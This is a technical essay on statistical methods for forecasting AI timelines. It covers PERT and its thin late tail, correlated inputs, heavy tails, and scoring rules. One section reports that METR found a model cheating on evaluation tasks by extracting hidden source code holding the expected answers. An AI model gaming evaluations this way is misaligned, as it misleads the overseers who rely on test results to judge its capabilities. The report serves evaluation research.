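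Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing rare values more often and then correcting for it. Suppose we want to estimate the probability of a wait longer than 38 years, which is 0.046% under the PERT curve. Ordinary sampling needs about 217,000 runs for a 10% relative error. If we draw from a flat distribution between 2 and 42 years, one draw in ten falls beyond year 38. We weight each of those draws by the PERT density divided by the flat density, and count the rest as zero. The average of these values estimates the probability with the same precision from about 2,150 runs.

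The method becomes risky when late dates have several possible causes, such as slow automation and a collapse in investment. If the modeller concentrates the draws on one cause, the simulation may miss the other. Bai and colleagues argue that leaving out the less likely causes often does little harm when tails are light, but warn that it can produce an underestimate. For complicated simulators, such as those used to test self-driving cars, a good sampling scheme may be too hard to design. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) therefore studies how reliable the estimate is when it is simply the share of runs in which the rare event occurs.

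More runs reduce only the sampling error. *Monaco*, which describes a software library for these simulations, notes that any conclusion depends on the model and the inputs being correct. In Epoch AI's run of Davidson's model, about 8,900 of the 10,000 samples reach full automation by 2100, so only about 89 lie beyond his 99% quantile for takeoff. The relative sampling error in the size of that tail is therefore about 11%, which is small compared with the uncertainty in his inputs.

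### Adding stages

Suppose a modeller splits the milestone with the estimate of 2, 12 and 42 years into four consecutive stages, each estimated at 0.5, 3 and 10.5 years. The stage estimates add up to the original ones, and the PERT mean of the total is still 15.3 years. But if the stages are independent, a slow stage will usually be combined with ordinary or fast ones, so the standard deviation of the total falls from 46% of the mean to 23%.

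| | Four independent stages | Four perfectly dependent stages |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.3 years | 15.3 years |
| Standard deviation | 3.6 years | 7.1 years |
| 95% quantile | 21.4 years | 28.3 years |
| 99% quantile | 24.1 years | 33.1 years |
| Later than 30 years | about 1 in 20,000 | 3.1% |

If the stages are perfectly dependent, each one falls at the same quantile of its own distribution, so the total has the same distribution as the original estimate. If they are independent, the total approaches a normal distribution as the number of stages grows, which is the effect the Polaris team relied on. A modeller who splits a forecast into more independent stages can therefore remove nearly all of its late tail without learning anything new about AI.

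Partial correlation limits this narrowing. If every pair of n stages has correlation ρ, the total's relative standard deviation is that of one stage multiplied by √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n]. Four stages with a correlation of 0.5 give 37%, and adding more stages cannot bring it below 33%. Adding stages together also shrinks heavy tails less than PERT tails. With four independent lognormal stages, the total is still roughly four times as likely as a given stage to exceed an extreme length.

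Independence makes late dates less likely when durations add up, but more likely when work happens in parallel and the slowest part sets the date. Suppose a milestone needs four capabilities developed in parallel, each with an estimate of 2, 12 and 42 years. If the four durations are independent, the median wait is 23 years and the chance of waiting longer than 30 years is 12%. If they are perfectly dependent, the median is 14.6 years and the chance is 3.1%.

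The original PERT calculation misses this effect because it follows a single path through the network. Naldi and Flamini cite a comparison by Yao and Chu on 20 networks of 135 tasks each, in which PERT's estimates of the mean were wrong by 24% on average. Those tasks had normal, exponential or uniform durations, so the result doesn't measure the error of the PERT curve itself.

Multiplying independent inputs widens the relative spread. If a model multiplies four independent quantities, each with a standard deviation of 46% of its mean, the product has a standard deviation of 109% of its own mean. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so a product of many independent positive factors tends towards a lognormal shape. A product of four bounded factors still has a maximum. If each factor has a PERT distribution from 2 to 42 with its mode at 12, that maximum is about 56 times the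 product's mean.

### Dividing by an uncertain rate

Many timelines are a distance divided by a speed, as in Davidson's simple estimate of takeoff. Set the distance to 1 and suppose an expert gives the speed as at least 0, most likely 0.25 and at most 1 per year. The PERT shape parameters are 2 and 4, as for the estimate of 2, 12 and 42 years. If R is the speed and T = 1/R is the time, T exceeds t years whenever R is below 1/t, so

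S(t) = 1 − (1 − 1/t)⁴(1 + 4/t)

For large t, the probability of taking longer than t years is about 10/t², so doubling a long wait divides the probability of exceeding it by about four. The exact probability of taking longer than 20 years is 2.3%, and the probability of taking longer than 100 years is 0.1%. The waiting time therefore has a fat tail, even though the speed has a bounded, bell-shaped distribution.

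*Tail representations for absolute, signed-power, inverse, and logarithmic moments* (Vila, Nakano and Castro, 2026) shows that if X has a beta distribution, the mean of 1/X^k is finite only when k is smaller than the first shape parameter. Here that parameter is 2 for the speed, so the mean time is finite, at 5 years, but its variance is infinite. Running the model once at the mean speed of one third would have given 3 years. The infinite variance also makes the usual standard error useless for the simulated mean, but doesn't affect simulated probabilities and quantiles.

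The chance of a long wait now depends on the shape of the speed distribution near its minimum, and the usual comparison between PERT and triangular distributions reverses.

| Distribution of the speed, from 0 to 1 per year | Longer than 20 years | Longer than 100 years | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERT, peak at 0.25 | 2.3% | 0.10% | 5.0 years |
| Triangular, peak at 0.25 | 1.0% | 0.04% | 3.7 years |
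| Flat | 5.0% | 1.0% | infinite |

The triangular distribution gave a thicker late tail than PERT when the estimate was of time itself. When the estimate is of speed and peaks at a quarter of the range, the triangular distribution gives less probability than PERT to speeds close to zero, and therefore less to very late dates. The flat distribution has a positive density at zero speed. *A Heavy-Tailed Algebra for Probabilistic Programming* (2023) proves that the reciprocal of such a variable has a density that falls as 1/t², too slowly for the mean to be finite.

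*The Quotient of Normal Random Variables* (2018) shows that dividing one normal variable by another produces the same kind of tail, with a density that falls as the inverse square. But if the mean speed is many standard deviations above zero, this tail contains too little probability for a forecaster to notice.

Raising the minimum speed from 0 to 0.05 removes the fat tail, because no wait can then exceed 20 years. The median barely changes, from 3.2 years to 3.1, but the chance of a wait longer than 15 years drops from 3.9% to about 0.5%. An expert might say "zero" or "five per cent a year" without much thought, but of the two, only zero allows for a century of delay.

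The fat tail also depends on slow speeds persisting from year to year. If the simulation instead drew an independent speed from the PERT curve every year, slow years would average out with fast ones, and the chance of needing more than 20 years would be less than 1 in 10^21. Neither a speed that never changes nor one that is redrawn independently every year is realistic. A shortage of chips might slow progress for a few years, while a missing idea might slow it for decades, so the modeller has to decide how long each cause of slow progress would last.

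Lognormal and log-uniform distributions avoid part of this problem because the reciprocal of either belongs to the same family. With other distributions, the tails depend on whether the range is applied to a quantity or to its reciprocal. Kwa applied his range to 1/v, the slowness of automation. A symmetric triangular distribution over that range puts 10% of draws above 3.6. If the symmetric triangular distribution were applied to v instead, between the same limits, only 1.7% of draws would be that slow.

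### When two extremes must coincide

Kwa argued that dates after 2036 would need both slow automation (a high 1/v) and a high β, the difficulty of further software progress. The table shows how often a simulation draws values above both his 3.6 for 1/v and his 0.9 for β. It is only an illustration based on his ranges (1.5 to 4.2 for 1/v and 0.3 to 1 for β), because the result also depends on how the two inputs are related and on where the triangular distributions peak, which Kwa doesn't state.

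| Shape of both inputs | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Perfectly dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular, peak halfway | 0.4% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Flat | 3.2% | 7.3% | 14% |

If the two inputs have independent triangular distributions, the probability that both are extreme is 9.9% × 4.1%, or about 0.4%. If they are perfectly dependent, the joint probability equals the smaller of the two individual probabilities, because every draw with β above 0.9 also has 1/v above 3.6. Switching from independent triangular distributions to perfectly dependent flat ones makes the joint extreme about 35 times as likely, without changing either range.

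These figures are not the model's probability of a date after 2036. The median date reaches 2036 once 1/v passes about 3.6, so at least half of the runs above that value give a date of 2036 or later. If the triangular distribution for 1/v peaks at the midpoint of its range, these late runs make up at least 5% of all runs, whatever their value of β. Kwa's statement that a late date needs both conditions is therefore too strong for individual runs, even in his own model.

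A modeller can make inputs depend on each other with a method that Iman and Conover published in 1982. *Improvements on the Development of Correlated Input Variables for Monte Carlo Simulation* (Henke, 2021) tests it for cost models. The method draws each input's values separately, generates a set of correlated normal numbers, and rearranges each input's values into the same rank order as those numbers. Each input keeps the values drawn for it, and only their pairing with the other inputs' values changes. Epoch AI's public code for Davidson's model also lets users set rank correlations between groups of inputs.

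A single correlation may still understate how often extremes coincide. If the underlying normal numbers have a correlation of 0.5 and one input is in its top 10%, the other has about a 32% chance of being in its own top 10%. For the top 1%, the chance is only 13%. If the modeller believes one event, such as an investment collapse, would push several inputs to their extremes, simulating that event directly is better. The computer first draws whether the collapse happens, then draws the inputs from distributions suited to that case.

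### Growth that accelerates or stalls

Feedback can stretch one end of a forecast much more than the other. Let S be the quality of AI software, starting at 1, and suppose it improves at the rate

S′ = g × S^(1 + k)

If k is zero, growth is exponential. If k is positive, each improvement speeds up the next by enough for growth to accelerate, and S reaches infinity after 1/(gk) years. If k is negative, improvements get harder to find faster than better software can compensate. The time to improve the software by a factor of M is

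(1 − M^(−k))/(gk)

or log(M)/g when k is zero. The table shows the wait for a millionfold improvement when S initially grows at a rate of fivefold a year.

| k | Time to a millionfold improvement | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 years | 2.1 years |
| 0.1 | 4.7 years | 6.2 years |
| 0 | 8.6 years | never |
| −0.1 | 18.5 years | never |
| −0.3 | 129 years | never |

So a symmetric range for k, from −0.3 to 0.3, gives a highly lopsided range of dates. The wait is still bounded, but a simulation that draws k from a symmetric distribution will produce dates with a long late tail.

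In Kwa's model, the automated share f follows an S-shaped curve, so 1/(1 − f) equals 1 + (CS/E)^v. If the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed, software improves at a rate roughly proportional to S^(1 + αv − β) when automation is nearly complete, so k equals αv − β. In his ranges αv is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so k is always negative. The model therefore can't reach infinity in finite time unless its inputs do, which Kwa intended as a conservative assumption.

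Bounded inputs still produce widely spread outputs. METR reports that AI efficiency in most simulations rises 1,000- to 10-million-fold by 2035, while research output rises only 300- to 3,000-fold. An early or late date in such a model can look much less extreme than the capability level in the same run.

A run in which AI software becomes infinitely good has left out some physical limit, but it can still give a useful date for a milestone that comes well before the limit matters. However, if the program crashes on the fastest runs and the modeller discards them, the forecast loses its earliest dates. Kwa stopped his trajectories at 99.9999% automation to keep the calculation stable, far beyond the 99% milestone he was forecasting.

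### What a cut-off year does to a mean

A simulation also has to stop at some date. Davidson's stops at 2100, when 11% of the runs in his main analysis have not reached full automation. For those runs, we know only that full automation comes after 2100, if at all. The median of 2043 would be the same whether they reached it in 2101 or never.

The mean depends on how the modeller treats the unfinished runs. The published mean for full automation is about 2051. A rough reconstruction from the published quantiles gives 2052 if the unfinished runs count as 2100 and 2046 if they are left out, so the published mean probably includes them as 2100. If they finished in 2200 on average, the mean would be 11 years later, and if they finished in 2500 on average, it would be 44 years later. If any of them never finished, there would be no finite mean.

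When a distribution has an infinite mean, the cut-off can determine the mean an analyst calculates. For the flat distribution of speeds from 0 to 1, counting every wait longer than 74 years as exactly 74 gives a mean wait of 5.3 years. Raising the cut-off to 1,000 years gives 7.9 years, and the mean keeps rising with the cut-off. An analyst who saw only one of these means might mistake it for an estimate of a typical wait.

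Cut-offs also make durations that begin late look shorter. In Davidson's simulations, one run in ten reaches 20% automation only after 2088 or doesn't reach it by 2100. A run that reaches 20% in 2090 enters the takeoff results only if it reaches full automation within ten years, so the slowest takeoffs are the most likely to be excluded. Extending the simulation would recover some of them, but the assumptions about spending and research would have to hold for another century. A modeller who keeps the cut-off can report the median, the quantiles below 89% and the 11% of runs that remain unfinished without guessing what happens after 2100.

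## Can a bounded, bell-shaped distribution represent a heavy tail?

A bounded distribution cannot, by definition, represent a heavy tail, because its survival probability drops to exactly zero at its upper limit. *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, gives an equivalent test: a distribution is heavy-tailed only if the average of e^(sX) is infinite for every positive s. If X can't exceed 42 years, that average can't exceed e^(42s), which is finite.

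In practice, though, no plan depends on whether AI takes ten thousand years or a million. Suppose a modeller takes the lognormal with a median of 10 years and a 90% quantile of 33.2 years, and cuts it off at 10,000 years. The result is bounded and therefore light-tailed, but every probability it gives is within one in a trillion of the original. A bounded distribution can therefore imitate a heavy tail as closely as any forecaster needs, although a PERT distribution over dates can't, because of its shape between the minimum and the maximum.

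### A hazard rate that always rises

For the estimate of 2, 12 and 42 years, the hazard rate at x years is

h(x) = z/[2(1 − z)(1 + 4z)], with z = (x − 2)/40

The table shows what this curve implies for a forecaster who keeps using it while the milestone has not arrived. The hazard rate is an instantaneous rate, like a speed in kilometres per hour, so it can exceed 100% a year. The third column gives the probability that the milestone arrives within the next twelve months.

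| Years waited so far | Hazard rate per year | Chance of arrival in the next year | Average further wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8% | 8% | 7.5 years |
| 22 | 17% | 16% | 4.4 years |
| 32 | 38% | 33% | 2.1 years |
| 38 | 98% | 68% | 10 months |
| 41 | 398% | 100% | 2 months |

After 38 years of failure, this forecaster must expect success within months. Most people would instead conclude that there is a serious obstacle.

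A rising hazard rate is sometimes right. A builder who has finished the walls and roof of a house is closer to completing it than one who has just dug the foundations, and someone who thinks AI is progressing steadily towards a known threshold could reasonably see it the same way. But PERT imposes this pattern whatever the expert believes. Its shape parameters p and q are never below 1, so the logarithm of its density curves downwards everywhere, and every density with that property has a hazard rate that never falls. Triangular and flat distributions also have hazard rates that never fall.

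At year 42 the forecast can no longer be updated. Updating on the fact that the milestone has not arrived means dividing by the probability of having waited this long, which is now zero, so the forecaster has to invent a new curve. In practice, forecasters would make changes before then. The AI Futures forecasters revise their dates every few months, and an expert who reached year 38 would presumably raise the maximum. But an expert who already knows they would do so believes today that the wait might exceed 42 years, and the curve should have included that possibility from the start.

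### How far a rising hazard rate limits the tail

If the hazard rate never falls, having waited s years can't improve the chance of waiting another t. In symbols,

S(s + t) ≤ S(s) × S(t)

A PERT curve that gives a 10% chance of a wait longer than 50 years can therefore give at most a 1% chance of one longer than 100. The 90% quantile, measured from today, also can't be more than 3.3 times the median, whatever weight the modeller puts on the mode. With the standard weight of 4, the ratio is at most 2.9, which occurs when the mode is at the minimum.

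These limits make it possible to test whether PERT could express people's actual forecasts. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, gives two in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. One is his own forecast for "transformative AI", which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The other is Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table also includes two surveys of AI researchers.

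| Forecast | Median wait | 90% quantile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2026 | 12 years | 100 years | 8.3 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 4 years | 25 years or more | 6 or more |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023, respondents who named years | 20 years | 50 years | 2.5 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 56 years | 99 years | 1.8 |

No PERT curve can reproduce either individual forecast. A PERT curve with Kokotajlo's median of four years puts at most 1.3% of the probability beyond year 25, where he puts at least 10%. A PERT curve with Ord's median puts at most 0.3% beyond year 100.

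A PERT curve can fit the survey answers closely. One that runs from today to year 120 and peaks at year 6 has 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of about 4, 20 and 50 years, almost the same as the typical answers of 5, 20 and 50. So PERT's tail isn't too thin for every forecaster. However, this curve puts the chance of waiting more than 100 years at about 1 in 4,000, while the gamma curve through the same median and 90% quantile puts it at 1 in 200. The survey answers can't be used to choose between the two curves, because the survey didn't ask about the last 10% of cases.

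### Why kurtosis is an imperfect guide

Statistical software often reports kurtosis, which looks like a ready-made measure of tail weight. To calculate it, one takes each value's distance from the mean in standard deviations, raises it to the fourth power and averages the results. Subtracting 3 gives the excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and 6 for an exponential one. For a standard PERT distribution, it is

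[7(p − q)² − 8pq]/(12pq)

The excess kurtosis of a PERT distribution runs from −0.67, when the mode is in the middle of the range, to 1.2, when it is at either end. The distribution for the estimate of 2, 12 and 42 years has an excess kurtosis of −0.38, so despite its long right side, it is less prone to extreme values than a normal distribution.

Textbooks used to describe kurtosis as a measure of how pointed a distribution is. Westfall (2014), in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P*, argues that it tells us virtually nothing about the peak and that its only unambiguous meaning concerns extreme values. That makes it relevant to tails, but it can still rank distributions misleadingly:

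- A PERT curve with its mode at the minimum has a higher kurtosis than a normal distribution, although only the normal allows arbitrarily long waits.
- The narrow lognormal with 80% of its probability between 8.8 and 11.4 years is formally heavy-tailed, but its excess kurtosis is only 0.17.
- A forecast of exactly 10 years, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of exactly 100 years instead, is bounded and has an excess kurtosis of about 995.

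Kurtosis is infinite or undefined for any power-law tail whose survival probability falls no faster than the inverse fourth power of the waiting time, so it can't distinguish a fairly fat tail from an extremely fat one. It also combines both ends of the distribution and doesn't depend on the units. A planner who wants to know the chance of waiting more than 50 years needs the survival probability at year 50.

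### How scoring rules treat an event outside the range

Scoring rules measure how good a forecast was once the outcome is known. The logarithmic score uses the probability density the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that density. The penalty grows without limit as the density approaches zero, and it is infinite for an outcome outside the distribution's bounds, where the density is zero. One such outcome makes the forecaster's average penalty infinite, however good the other forecasts were.

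This severity reflects how evidence accumulates. To compare two forecasters over many events, a Bayesian multiplies the probabilities each gave to what happened. If a forecaster gave zero probability to even one of those outcomes, their product is zero and stays zero however well they forecast later events.

The continuous ranked probability score is milder. It compares the forecaster's cumulative probability with the outcome at every date, squares the differences and adds them up, so the penalty is measured in years. The table shows the scores of the PERT curve for 2, 12 and 42 years at five possible arrival dates.

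| Year of arrival | Logarithmic penalty | Ranked probability penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.0 | 1.8 years |
| 30 | 4.7 | 10.8 years |
| 41 | 11.8 | 21.6 years |
| 43 | infinite | 23.6 years |
| 60 | infinite | 40.6 years |

Under the ranked score, crossing the bound brings no special penalty, and each further year of delay adds about one year to the score. The Brier score, which squares the error in a yes-or-no forecast, is even less sensitive. If the question is whether the milestone will arrive by year 42 and it doesn't, a forecaster who was 100% certain it would gets the maximum penalty of 1, while one who said 99% gets 0.98. Under the logarithmic score, the first forecaster's penalty is infinite and the second's is 4.6.

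An expert can easily avoid the infinite penalty, though it may seem too harsh for someone who says zero but means "very small". Suppose a modeller keeps 99% of the probability on the PERT curve and spreads the other 1% evenly over years 42 to 142. If the milestone arrives within the original range, the logarithmic penalty rises by only 0.01. If it arrives in year 43, the penalty is 9.2 instead of infinity.

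For AI, the lower bound will be tested long before the upper one. If the solution to a famous mathematical problem that was reported in September 2026 is confirmed, anyone who estimated in December 2024 that solving it would take at least two years already has an infinite penalty.

### Which decisions depend on the tail

Suppose the PERT curve for 2, 12 and 42 years is right in nine cases out of ten, but in the tenth an unexpected obstacle delays the milestone until year 100. The table shows how much that possibility changes several quantities a planner might care about.

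| Quantity | PERT alone | With a 10% chance of a 100-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 14.6 years | 15.7 years |
| Chance that a five-year project finishes before the milestone | 95% | 96% |
| Benefit of 1 a year until the milestone, discounted at 3% a year | 11.8 | 13.8 |
| Benefit of 1 a year until the milestone, no discounting | 15.3 | 23.8 |
| Final value of an asset that starts at 1 and grows 5% a year until the milestone | 2.3 | 16.9 |

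The median hardly moves, so a person who only wants to know whether AI is more likely to arrive before or after 2040 can ignore the obstacle. So can anyone choosing a project that has its effect once, in the near future. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives the example of a book that needs about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so that risk alone leaves the book with about 80% of its value. The calculation uses only the probability of arrival within five years.

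Ongoing benefits depend on the mean wait, which the obstacle raises by more than half. Discounting removes most of that effect because it gives little weight to distant years.

Growth has the opposite effect. Ord's example is Giving What We Can, an organisation he co-founded in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities. Seventeen years later, more than 10,000 people had joined. If a project's value kept growing at a constant rate until AI arrived, nearly all its expected value could come from the longest waits. With a heavy-tailed distribution, the expected value would be infinite at any positive growth rate, which is the condition on e^(sX) that Nair and colleagues use to define a heavy tail. No organisation grows at a constant rate for centuries, so the planner has to estimate when growth would stop, and that estimate may matter as much as the choice of distribution.

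Decisions about precautions depend mostly on the early end of the distribution. Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability. Arrival in the current term would usually be its most urgent concern because it would have the least time to act.

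### What can be done to rescue PERT

Bounded distributions suit quantities that really have bounds, such as the success probabilities in the cyber-risk method of Murray and colleagues, provided the end points match the real limits. This reasoning doesn't extend to waiting times. No AI milestone can arrive after the sun has destroyed the Earth, but that limit is billions of years away and doesn't justify a maximum of 42 years. Dividing by a bounded quantity can also still produce a heavy tail, as the simulations above showed.

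A modeller can also raise the maximum from 42 years to 200, which makes PERT give a 5% chance of a wait longer than 100 years. But this moves the median from 14.6 years to about 35 and cuts the chance of arrival within ten years from 26% to 12%. An expert who adds a remote possibility of long delay probably doesn't mean to more than double the typical wait. Raising the weight on the mode would pull the median back, but it would thin the tail again. As long as the median is 14.6 years, the rule for rising hazard rates limits the chance of a wait longer than 100 years to 0.9%, whatever the maximum and the weight.

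Lowering the weight on the most likely value from 4 puts more probability near the existing maximum, year 42. At a weight of zero, the curve is flat and the hazard rate at year 38 falls from 98% to 25%. A lower weight helps an expert who is sure of the range but unsure where the answer lies within it. However, the hazard rate still rises without limit as year 42 approaches, and the distribution gives no probability to later years. A weight of zero also discards the expert's most likely value.

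Applying PERT to the logarithm of the wait is a much more effective change. Each equal step along the curve's axis then multiplies the wait by the same factor. Such a curve, running from 1.7 to 5,400 years with a peak at 5.7, has 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of 3, 12 and 100 years, which match Ord's forecast. Its hazard rate falls from about 5% a year at year 12 to 1% at year 100, and keeps falling until about year 2,000. Although the distribution is bounded, it behaves like a heavy-tailed one over any period that matters to a planner.

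This version loses much of PERT's convenience. An expert is unlikely to volunteer 5,400 years as a maximum, so the modeller has to ask for quantiles and work backwards from them. The "most likely value" also changes meaning. The curve peaks at 5.7 years on the logarithmic scale, but the most likely year is about 2.6 years away, because equal steps on that scale cover fewer years at the early end. The curve also still has a lower bound. It gives no chance of arrival within 1.7 years, whereas Ord told Wiblin in an August 2026 interview that he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months.

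Finally, the tail hardly moved the median in the example with the 100-year obstacle, so a modeller who reports only the median may be able to ignore it. The example doesn't justify ignoring the tail when publishing a 90% or 99% quantile from the same curve, or when using the mean in a cost-benefit calculation. Even a modeller who reports only the median is assuming that PERT has put it in the right place, and the earlier examples showed that misreading the expert's maximum can move it by nine years.

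### Evidence from delayed projects

All this matters only if the wait for AI might be much longer than expected. We have no past arrivals of AI to compare with, but we do have records of other technical work that took longer or cost more than planned. For *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues collected data on 5,392 information technology projects completed between 2002 and 2014. The planned figures were typically "most likely" estimates, like the mode in a three-point estimate.

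The median project cost what its planners had expected, but the average project cost 1.8 times its planned amount. Above twice the planned cost, the probability density of overruns fell roughly as their size to the power −2.3. The probability of an overrun exceeding a given size therefore fell as that size to the power −1.3, so doubling the size made such overruns only about 2.5 times rarer. Two statistical tests rejected a lognormal but not a power law.

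The figures for schedules are more relevant to timelines, and they show a thinner tail. Among 962 projects, the probability density of the ratio of actual to planned duration fell as the ratio to the power −3.3 once the ratio exceeded 1.08. This implies that a project more than 8% late has about a 7% chance of taking over 3.5 times as long as planned. In the running example, 42 is also 3.5 times 12, but PERT gives no probability to a wait longer than 42.

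Only 29 of the 367 firms that Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached supplied data, and firms that track their performance may be better at controlling it. The data also leave out cancelled projects, which correspond to milestones that never arrive. Both omissions probably make the tail look thinner than it is. On the other hand, the largest cost overrun came from a small job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000, and large ratios are easier to reach from a tiny base. For schedules, the test failed to reject a power law, which is weaker than confirming one. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite an earlier study by Little, which found that a lognormal fitted the schedule overruns of 106 projects at one company.

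Flyvbjerg and colleagues also propose that fat tails arise because parts of a computer system depend on one another, so a problem in one can spread to many. They simulated projects with 300 components, one linked to 25 others and another to 75, and obtained overruns consistent with a power law. The result is only suggestive, because they chose those two highly connected components in advance. It also illustrates how a bounded process can produce what looks like a fat tail, since 300 components with a limit on each one's overrun have a maximum total cost.

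Nair and colleagues warn that researchers in many fields have announced heavy tails on the basis of flawed statistical methods, and that more careful work later showed some of these to be false discoveries. Flyvbjerg and colleagues used one of the more careful methods, but software projects may not resemble AI research. A company that orders a payroll system knows that such systems can be built, while nobody knows whether a superhuman researcher can be, which suggests a heavier tail for AI.

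Competition suggests a lighter tail. Several companies are pursuing the same milestone, and the first to reach it sets the date. If three independent efforts each had a power-law tail with exponent 2.3, the chance that all three were very late would fall with exponent 6.9. But if one obstacle could stop all of them, such as a missing idea or a ban, the exponent would stay at 2.3.

### An interval from 13 to 11,400 hours

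Measurements of time horizons are an example of wide uncertainty within AI itself. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task it could complete half the time. The model cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden source code containing the expected answer. When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

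The top of that last interval is 160 times the estimate, while the estimate is only 5.5 times the bottom, so the interval is lopsided even on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary PERT curve would represent it poorly. With 13, 71 and 11,400 hours as the three-point estimate, the curve's median would be about 1,500 hours. Applying PERT to the logarithms of those values would give a median of 109 hours.

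Even so, the interval is poor evidence that progress in AI is heavy-tailed. METR explains that discarding the attempts left it with no data for several informative long tasks, so the interval is wide mainly because of a gap in the test. Adding tasks can narrow such a gap. In January, METR (2026) had increased its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which made the intervals for recent models significantly tighter. METR did not consider any of the June figures robust, and it concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

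A wide interval in hours also becomes much narrower when converted to years. Going from 13 to 11,400 hours takes about ten doublings. At the 4.5-month doubling time assumed in the forecast behind *AI 2027*, ten doublings take less than four years. The uncertainty about dates would be heavy-tailed only if the doubling time might become very long.

### A heavy tail from not knowing the odds

The best argument for a heavy tail doesn't require any data on delays. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, studies why some things that have lasted a long time tend to last longer still. Suppose an event has the same chance of happening every year, but nobody knows what that chance is. If the forecaster thinks every hazard rate from 0 to K is equally likely, the survival probability is

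S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt)

For large t, this is close to 1/(Kt), which is a fat tail. Each possible hazard rate gives an exponential curve, which is not heavy-tailed. The heavy tail appears because a long wait is evidence that the true rate is low, so the forecaster's estimate of it keeps falling.

If K is 20% a year, the median wait is 8 years, but the chance of waiting more than 42 years is 12%, and the chance of waiting more than 100 is 5%. This long tail depends on giving some probability to rates near zero. Ord shows that if the forecaster is certain that the rate exceeds some positive minimum, the tail eventually becomes exponential. In this example, a minimum of 2% a year reduces the chance of waiting more than 100 years from 5% to 0.8%.

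The hazard rate for an AI milestone may not be constant, since spending on research has been growing fast. Ord finds that the tail is still fat if the rate grows as a power of time, though the survival probability then falls faster. The tail is no longer fat if the rate grows exponentially. If the hazard rate started at an unknown level and kept growing by 10% a year, like the number of researchers in Kwa's model after 2029, the forecaster's estimate of the rate would eventually settle at about 10%, and the survival probability would halve roughly every seven years. If research stopped growing and the milestone still hadn't arrived, the rate would again be constant and unknown, and the tail would be fat again. The argument for a heavy tail therefore depends largely on how likely AI research is to stop growing.

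## What can be used instead, and at what cost?

A modeller who finds PERT's late tail too thin can thicken the curve within the expert's range, extend it past the maximum, or describe several possible futures separately. All of these need information that a three-point estimate doesn't contain, such as what the expert meant by "maximum" or how likely a century's delay is. The modeller therefore usually has to ask the expert another question, often a hard one.

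### Adding a flat layer to PERT

The smallest change is the beta-rectangular distribution, which Hahn (2008), in *Mixture densities for project management activity times*, proposed for project scheduling. It is a weighted average of a beta curve and a flat curve over the same range. On the 0-to-1 scale its density is

θ × (beta density) + (1 − θ)

where θ is the weight on the beta curve. If the beta curve has PERT's shape parameters, θ = 1 gives ordinary PERT. The flat layer raises the whole curve by the same amount, so the peak stays at the expert's most likely value.

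For the estimate of 2, 12 and 42 years, a 20% flat layer raises the chance of a wait longer than 30 years from 3.1% to 8.5%, and the chance of one longer than 38 years from 0.05% to 2.0%. The median rises only from 14.6 to 15.4 years. The modeller can choose the weight by asking the expert for one more probability. If the expert gives a 10% chance of a wait longer than 30 years, θ is about 0.74, which means a flat layer of about 26%.

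A flat layer adds probability equally across the range, but estimators often err in one direction. *Robust project management with the tilted beta distribution* (Hahn and López Martín, 2015) cites a study in which software project managers were twice as likely to be too optimistic as too pessimistic. The paper replaces the flat layer with a sloping one, so that an independent reviewer can add probability mainly at the late end. With a 20% layer that rises from zero at year 2, the chance of a wait longer than 30 years is 12.7% and the median is 16.4 years. The triangular distribution gives almost the same chance but a median of 17.5 years.

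*An alternative for robust estimation in Project Management* criticizes Hahn's mixture because its cumulative probability has no closed formula and its parameters are hard to interpret. The missing formula hardly matters in a simulation, which can draw from the two curves separately. A more serious drawback for timelines is that the distribution still ends at year 42, although a 20% flat layer cuts the hazard rate at year 38 from 98% a year under PERT to 26%.

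### The lognormal

A lognormal has no upper limit, so the modeller has to treat the expert's maximum as a quantile. If b is the most likely value and c is the 95% quantile, then

σ = [√(1.645² + 4 ln(c/b)) − 1.645]/2

median = b × e^(σ²)

A lognormal with a mode of 12 years and a 95th percentile of 42 has a σ of about 0.57, a median of 16.5 years and a mean of 19.4. It gives a 14.7% chance of waiting longer than 30 years and a 1.1% chance of waiting longer than 60. Its hazard rate is about 9% a year at both year 22 and year 38, so a forecaster who has waited 38 years doesn't have to expect success within months.

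This fit doesn't use the minimum, but that matters little here because the curve gives only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a wait shorter than 2 years. Shifting the curve to start at year 2 and refitting it gives a median of 16.6 years and a 1.2% chance of a wait longer than 60 years.

Fitting a curve to a mode and a 95% quantile has a precedent in medicine. *Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations* (2020) compared this method with fitting to three quantiles, using beta curves for probabilities. Asking for two values instead of three takes less of the expert's time, but the two methods produced different curves.

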